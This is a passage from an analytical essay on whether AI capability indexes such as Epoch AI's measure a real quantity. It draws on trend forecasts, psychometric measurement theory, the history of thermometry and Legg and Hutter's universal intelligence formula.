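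This conversion is exact only for the two models that fix the scale. It turns o3's original score into 146.7, close to the 147.1 in the September data, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's into 139.8, which is 2 points too low. With that margin in mind, the forecast can be compared with the records:

| Date | Forecast from GPT-5 at 13.1 points a year | Actual record |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 161.0 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
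| 9 November 2026 | 166.5 | 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, on the revised index) |

The forecast was very accurate for June but too low for November. To get from 174 to 192 by October 2028, the index needs to rise only about 9 points a year.

The paper's formula converts the same line into a time horizon of about 39 hours for November 2026. In its update that month, METR estimated that the leading models had a time horizon of about a working week, which they reached slightly sooner than METR had forecast.

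These successes cover little more than a year, and extending the earlier trend would have given a badly wrong forecast. GPT-4 Turbo scored 127 points in April 2024. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, scores would reach about 149 in November 2026, but GPT-5 had passed that level 15 months earlier.

### Which forecasts depend on the scale

Forecasting which model will lead requires only the order of the scores, as does working out how many months one developer is behind another. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex set a record of 156.2 in February 2026, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July. On these scores, Moonshot took five months to pass OpenAI's mark, and stretching the scale would not change that because the scores would stay in the same order.

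Changing the index's scale also leaves unchanged the date when models are forecast to reach a given benchmark score, provided the forecaster converts every index value, including those on the trend line. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. With the difficulty and slope in Epoch AI's description of its method, a score of 90% on WeirdML corresponds to an index value of about 173, which models would reach in March 2027 on the September trend. If the forecaster converts every index value *C* to the exponential scale *e*^(*C*/10), the trend line becomes a curve but crosses the 90% mark on the same day.

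Converting the past scores to another scale and drawing a new straight line through them changes the forecast. A straight line through GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reaches the 90% mark in February 2027 on the ECI, but around August 2028 on that exponential scale. Because forecasters tend to draw straight lines, the choice of scale affects their predictions, and later results can show which line predicted better. Fable 5.2's score is already past the mark, which favours the ECI's line. That makes the ECI more useful for extrapolation, but it doesn't mean that every ECI point represents the same amount of capability.

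Whether capability is accelerating depends on the scale, even when every predicted score stays the same. Epoch AI's broken line, for example, bends at about 127 points. Counting each point below 127 as 1.85 points, and leaving those above unchanged, makes the line straight, at 15.5 points a year from 2021 onwards. The models keep their order, and their expected scores don't change if the analyst reshapes the benchmark curves to match. The reshaped curves would be less tidy than logistic ones, but they would fit the benchmark results equally well.

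## What would make capability a real quantity

Benchmark scores alone do not determine how a capability scale should be spaced. Temperature once posed a similar problem. People could tell hot from cold long before they knew whether a degree meant the same thing at the top of a thermometer as at the bottom, and nobody now doubts that temperature is a quantity. Psychologists still argue about whether human intelligence is a quantity, though they have assigned numbers to it for more than a century.

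### Order, distance, cause and law

A capability score could meet any of four standards, and each would permit a different kind of claim:

| Standard | What has to be true | Claim it would permit |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent order | Any fair choice of tests ranks the models the same way | B is more capable than A |
| Meaningful intervals | Equal steps in the score are equal steps in capability | Progress was faster this year than last |
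| Common cause | One property of the models produces their scores on many tests | B beats A at law and at coding for the same reason |
| Laws under intervention | Changing that property has effects that people can calculate in advance | Raising B's capability by this much will have that effect |

The standards get stronger from top to bottom, but only roughly, since a common cause need not come in equal units.

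Temperature puts things in a consistent order because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. If tea warms a spoon and the spoon warms an ice cube, the tea will warm the ice cube too. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same condition, transitivity, as a possible starting point for an AI scale. Any average score meets it automatically, because the order of numbers is transitive, so the harder requirement is that different tests agree. Tests of people often disagree. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, points out that one person clearly does better than another if they correctly answer every question the other does and some more. Many pairs of people can't be ranked that way. GPT-5 would beat GPT-4 on almost any collection of tests, but the order of the leading models in any given month may depend on which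 tests are used.

Simple physical rules support the spacing of the temperature scale. Equal amounts of water at 20 and 40 degrees settle at about 30 when mixed. A critic could stretch the scale and rewrite this rule to match, just as an analyst can stretch the ECI and rewrite its link function. But the critic would also have to complicate the rules for gases, heat engines and radiation, which are simple on the same temperature scale.

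Test scores have no such support. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) explains how this affects judging schools by their pupils' progress. Suppose one school's pupils go from 15 points to 20 and another's from 25 to 31. The second school looks better by a point. But if each point at the lower end represents one and a half times as much learning as a point at the upper end, the first school did better, because its gain is worth 7.5 upper-end points against the second's 6.

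People can sometimes compare gaps without having a unit. Lewis gives the example of democracy. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly much larger than the first. Such judgments do more than rank the countries, but they don't give a rate of progress.

Thermometers agree because they respond to a common cause, faster molecular motion, which makes mercury expand and raises the pressure of a gas. In people, Krakauer reports, general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so psychologists keep finding nearly the same dimension. Proposed causes include a "mental energy", the brain's processing speed and a particular network of brain regions. But the dimension could be just as stable if it were only a summary of many abilities. *Some things to know about achieving artificial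 general intelligence* (2025) similarly complains that AI benchmarks show whether a system got the answer right but not whether it used general intelligence to do so.

Temperature meets the last standard best. An engine that takes in heat at 100°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most 21% of that heat into work. At 200°C the limit is 38%, and an engineer can calculate this before building anything. IQ scores help to predict grades and job performance, but nobody knows how to raise a person's general ability by ten points and calculate what else will change. AI developers are better placed because they can intervene, and they know that ten times the training compute will remove about a third of the reducible loss. But they have no law that includes capability, which would let them calculate, for example, how much of an accountant's work a model could do after a given rise in some score.

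### Michell's test

In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argues that scientists must first show that an attribute has the structure of a quantity and then build instruments to measure it. Amounts of a quantity add up. A three-metre length consists exactly of a one-metre length and a two-metre length, which is why a number and a unit can describe it. Many things, such as grammar and family relationships, have structure without being quantities. Whether an ability is a quantity is therefore a question of fact, and Michell accuses psychologists of building instruments without investigating it.

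Michell calls a science pathological when its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously testing it and then ignore or disguise the omission. In psychology, the disguise was S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, which lets any scoring rule count as measurement. Michell checked 44 psychology books and found that 39 used some version of this wording, while none used anything like the physicists' definition. AI researchers can also assume that they are measuring a quantity without testing it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* uses a hypothetical capability score from an item response model as its example of an interval scale, but Michell would want somebody to test whether such a score forms one.

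The demand is less strict than it sounds. Nobody can add temperatures by pouring two buckets of water at 30 degrees together, and Michell accepts that the evidence for temperature is entirely indirect. In 1964 Luce and Tukey showed how psychologists could get indirect evidence too. Their method, additive conjoint measurement, needs two factors that jointly affect a result, and it uses only the order of the results. Michell's illustration uses ability and motivation. Here it is with invented scores:

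| | Low motivation | Medium motivation | High motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 20 | 45 |
| Ben | 20 | 28 | 60 |
| Cara | 45 | 60 | 90 |

Ana with medium motivation ties with Ben with low motivation, at 20, so the step from low to medium motivation exactly makes up for the difference in ability between Ana and Ben. Ben with high motivation ties with Cara with medium motivation, at 60, so the step from medium to high makes up for the difference between Ben and Cara. If ability and motivation are quantities that add together, the two steps combined must make up for the difference between Ana and Cara, and Ana with high motivation should tie with Cara with low motivation. They do tie, at 45. If Cara had scored 52 with low motivation, no respacing of the scores could have made the two factors add up.

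The table also shows how the distances between people compare. Ana with high motivation beats Ben with medium motivation, so the step from medium to high is larger than the gap between Ana and Ben. That step equals the gap between Ben and Cara, so Cara is further ahead of Ben than Ben is ahead of Ana.

A failed test would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that ability isn't a quantity or that motivation helps able people more. Noise in real scores is also a problem, since the method depends on exact ties. In *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, Domingue (2014) used a statistical version of the method that allows for noise to check a reading test designed to have equal intervals. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* studies such checks with 250 and 1,000 test-takers. The ECI covers 264 models,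 but most of them have taken only a minority of its benchmarks.

The ECI's formula fails the test for conjoint measurement. Its two factors are the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, but benchmarks also have different slopes, so ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 130 on the index and easier for a model at 150. No respacing of the percentage scores can turn that pattern into capability minus difficulty. Capability might still be a quantity, but conjoint measurement can't be used to support the index.

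Hints might work better as the second factor. The Stanford researchers who gave models part of a worked solution found that longer hints can substitute for training compute. An experimenter could look for cases where a weak model with a long hint performs as well as a strong model with a short one, then check whether the remaining ties occur where they must if the effects of model and hint add together.

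### Realists and operationalists

*Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2004) is the best-known reply to Michell. It concedes that his objection applies to older test theory but denies that it applies to item response theory. Borsboom and Mellenbergh argue that Luce and Tukey's conjoint measurement only represents observed relations, whereas an item response model is meant to explain them. Researchers using such a model assume that a hidden trait causes people's answers, derive predictions from the model and check them. They regularly reject models that fit badly. The check tests several assumptions together, including the shape of the curve linking the trait to the answers, but scientists can never test a hypothesis entirely on its own. Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that the Rasch model, in which every question has the same slope, is itself a version of conjoint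 measurement that allows for chance.

Michell (2004) answered that these measurement claims depend entirely on the weakest part of the models, the assumed form of the errors. If pupils answered every question up to their level and none beyond it, their results would show their order but not the distances between them. An item response model derives those distances from how gradually success gives way to failure as questions get harder, so it needs an assumption about why people sometimes miss questions they could have answered. That assumption looks especially doubtful for AI models. For instance, much of the gradual slope in GPT-5's results on METR's tasks comes from differences between tasks of similar length, and a different selection of tasks would change the slope.

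Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right that assuming a hidden trait in order to test it is normal scientific practice. But the test must be able to fail, and a test of the ECI's spacing hardly can, because curves that imply different distances between points on the index fit the benchmark scores about equally well.

Operationalists avoid the dispute by denying that there is an underlying quantity to measure. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept means no more than the set of operations used to apply it. The psychologist Edwin Boring had already said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. On this view, the ECI is whatever Epoch AI's procedure produces, and its units are equal because the procedure defines them as equal.

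Strict operationalism is clear and honest, but it makes revising a measure hard to justify. When Epoch AI revised its index, o3's score rose by about 3 points. A realist can call that a correction, but a strict operationalist has to say that Epoch AI started measuring a different quantity and has no grounds for preferring it to the old one.

An index can also be useful without measuring anything. Michell notes that a test predicts an outcome well if its scores correlate with it, whether or not the scores reflect a quantity. An insurer can predict claims from postcodes without treating postcodes as amounts of something. The ECI's success at predicting time horizons likewise doesn't require it to measure a quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* treats the main philosophical accounts of measurement as mostly not in direct competition, and people can combine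 them. Someone could be an operationalist about today's index while hoping that a later one will measure something real.

### How temperature became a scale

The philosopher Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists built a temperature scale when they had no correct thermometer to check it against. They began with the sense of touch. Early instruments had no numbers and relied on a liquid or trapped air that expanded when warmed. People trusted these instruments because they mostly agreed with touch, and then used them to overrule touch in cases such as lukewarm water, which feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one but gives a single reading on the instrument.

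Putting numbers on temperature required fixed points. Choosing them took complex empirical work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes on measurement, even though textbooks treat the zero of the Celsius scale as arbitrary. Boiling water turned out to be unreliable. One eighteenth-century thermometer marked two boiling points, 204°F for water that begins to boil and 212°F for water that boils vigorously. Water without dissolved air could get well above 100°C before boiling. In 1777, a Royal Society committee recommended that instrument makers use the steam instead, because its temperature was steadier.

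The spacing of the degrees between the fixed points still had to be settled. Thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 can disagree everywhere in between. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, one filled with alcohol reads about 44 and one filled with water about 26. To find the best liquid, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and compared each thermometer's reading with the temperature he calculated. Mercury came closest. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

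Scientists learned to measure temperature in stages, each of which relied on the one before and then corrected it. In the 1840s Victor Regnault reasoned that two thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed well. This ruled out mercury without assuming any theory of heat, though it didn't prove that air was right. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule on expanding gases showed how far air thermometers departed from the new scale.

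AI measurement resembles this history in some ways and not in others:

| | Thermometry | AI measurement |
|---|---|---|
| First ordering | People mostly agree about what is hotter | People mostly agree about models years apart, less about current rivals |
| Range of an instrument | Mercury freezes at −39°C and alcohol boils at 78°C | Every benchmark has a floor and a ceiling |
| Repeating a measurement | Easy | Easy, since researchers can reset a model and run it again |
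| Disagreement over spacing | A few degrees between mercury and alcohol | An exponential between index points and minutes |
| Fixed points | Melting ice and steam | Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 |
| Response to being measured | None | Developers train for benchmarks, and designers fit benchmarks to current models |
| Theory | Thermodynamics | Laws for loss, but none for capability |

The missing fixed points may be the easiest gap to fill. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes scales with reference points familiar to people, like the freezing and boiling points of water. It recommends attaching human results to the difficulty of individual questions, because a human average on a whole benchmark stops being useful once a harder benchmark replaces that one. Fithian similarly generalises METR's method by taking any outside label on the tasks, such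 as the time people need, and estimating how difficulty for AI changes with it. A model's "anchored capability" is then the label value at which it has an even chance of success. One of Fithian's checks on such a scale is whether it captures what people wanted to measure. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* acknowledges that human anchors have a weakness, since tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for AI.

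Analysts could also apply Regnault's test by building two indexes from separate sets of benchmarks and comparing the gaps between models. When Epoch AI's team dropped benchmarks at random, the estimated pace of progress changed only moderately, which is fairly good agreement for a young field. But all of those fits used the same logistic curve, so an error in the curve's shape could affect every one of them.

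### Capability defined by a formula

Some researchers have tried to start from theory instead. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, test or problem that a computer could simulate. The agent acts, the environment responds and hands out rewards, and the rewards in one environment can never total more than 1. The agent's intelligence is

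$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here *V* is agent *π*'s expected total reward in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Treating every possible outcome as equally likely also fails, because no method would then beat any other on average and general intelligence would be impossible, as Hernández-Orallo explains in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2019). Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits and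 gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

A more damaging problem is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine. Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | Reward of agent X | Reward of agent Y | Program length on machine 1 | Program length on machine 2 |
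|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 bits | 8 bits |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 5 bits | 3 bits |
| R | 0 | 1 | 10 bits | 5 bits |

On machine 1, X scores 0.113 and Y scores 0.095. On machine 2, X scores 0.004 and Y scores 0.158. The ranking reverses even though neither agent's behavior changes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved an extreme case of this. AIXI is a theoretical agent defined to get the highest possible score when the score and the agent use the same machine. If the score uses a different machine, AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable strategy, however bad, can come arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Their key construction gives great weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular strategy, but gives no reward after the first departure from it.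 An agent that gives this environment enough weight always follows the strategy, so it never learns whether departing would really end the rewards.

Changing the machine does much less harm in pure prediction, where it adds only a limited number of mistakes, than it does when an agent acts and can lose everything on one move. Machines that do this much harm are contrived, and a sensible one might give sensible rankings. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a partial repair, which is to choose symmetrical weights under which an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. But Leike and Hutter see no answer in sight to which machine is the natural one, so the formula leaves to judgment what it was supposed to settle. It is also impossible to compute exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to approximate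 it to build a practical test.

Even with a perfect machine, we couldn't use the formula to decide between the shared-ability account and the coverage account, because it defines generality as weighted coverage. It adds up rewards regardless of how the agent earned them. Since the weights shrink, a finite set of environments accounts for nearly all of the total, and a large enough table of memorised responses could come as close as you like to the best possible score. Under Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires skills, that table would be rated very differently from a fast learner.

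### An ability, an index, a profile or a set of outcomes

The most ambitious view of what capability scores describe is that capability is a real ability that current instruments measure badly. Thermometers were useful for well over a century before Thomson defined absolute temperature, so the lack of a theory of capability today doesn't prove that no such ability exists. In the view's favor, scores on different tests rise together, and training can carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Its supporters still need to explain what the ability is inside a model, and they need a falsifiable test of whether equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in ability.

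Others regard a capability score as something like a price index, which summarises prices but doesn't cause them to rise. Statisticians choose a basket of goods, weight each by how much households spend on it and publish an average, which governments find indispensable. If bread rises by 10% and phones fall by 20%, a household that spends four-fifths of its money on bread sees prices rise by 4%, and one that divides its money equally sees them fall by 5%. Neither figure is wrong, because the two households weight the goods differently. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) explain that one can likewise treat a concept such as hospital quality as the name of something real or as a label that people define for a purpose.

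Capability indexes are less well founded than consumer price indexes in two respects. Household spending supplies the weights for prices, but there is no comparable way to decide how much chess should count against law. Prices are also all measured in money, while benchmark scores only count correct answers. An index that weighted each kind of work by the wages people earn for it would be closer to a price index.

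A third position is to publish a profile of several abilities instead of a single number. Krakauer suggests talking about the dimension of intelligence, so that different animals and machines can be competent in different regions of a larger space. Kearns explains that a separate entry for mathematics is justified only if mathematics tests correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of history or geography. If every test correlates equally with every other, "mathematics" is just another name for doing well on benchmarks. Hernández-Orallo would also separate generality from level, since an agent that is equally bad at everything is perfectly general. A profile shows strengths and weaknesses that an average hides, but each entry needs a unit, so Michell's question has to be answered separately for each ability.

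Lewis would rather argue about specific outcomes. Someone worried about AI and cybersecurity can look at incidents, insurance premiums, recorded software flaws and reports from people in the field. For AI as a whole, Lewis thinks economic figures such as employment are the least bad summary, because people already know why they matter. But outcomes arrive late and have many causes. Insurance premiums, for example, depend on the insurance market as well as on attackers. Lewis doesn't conclude that "capability" is a meaningless word. It would be a mistake to define musicianship as the speed at which someone plays notes, which implies that musicianship is something a definition can get wrong.

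One reader replied to Lewis by asking whether any measure that matters is failing to improve quickly. If none is, the reader argued, the exact shape of the curve will usually make little difference to what people should do. The comparison with a price index supports part of this argument, because when every price in the basket rises, the index rises whatever weights are chosen. Another reader countered that AI models have improved at grammar and vocabulary without becoming better writers. The first reader thought the largest models had become slightly better writers, and suspected that developers care more about code and mathematics.

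The reply is persuasive about whether to prepare for more capable AI, but much less persuasive about when. Straight lines drawn through the same two models on two differently spaced scales reached a 90% score on WeirdML at dates a year and a half apart. The size of a capability gain also matters to a company deciding whether another tenfold increase in training compute is worth the money, though the company can learn much of what it needs by testing the models on the work it wants done.
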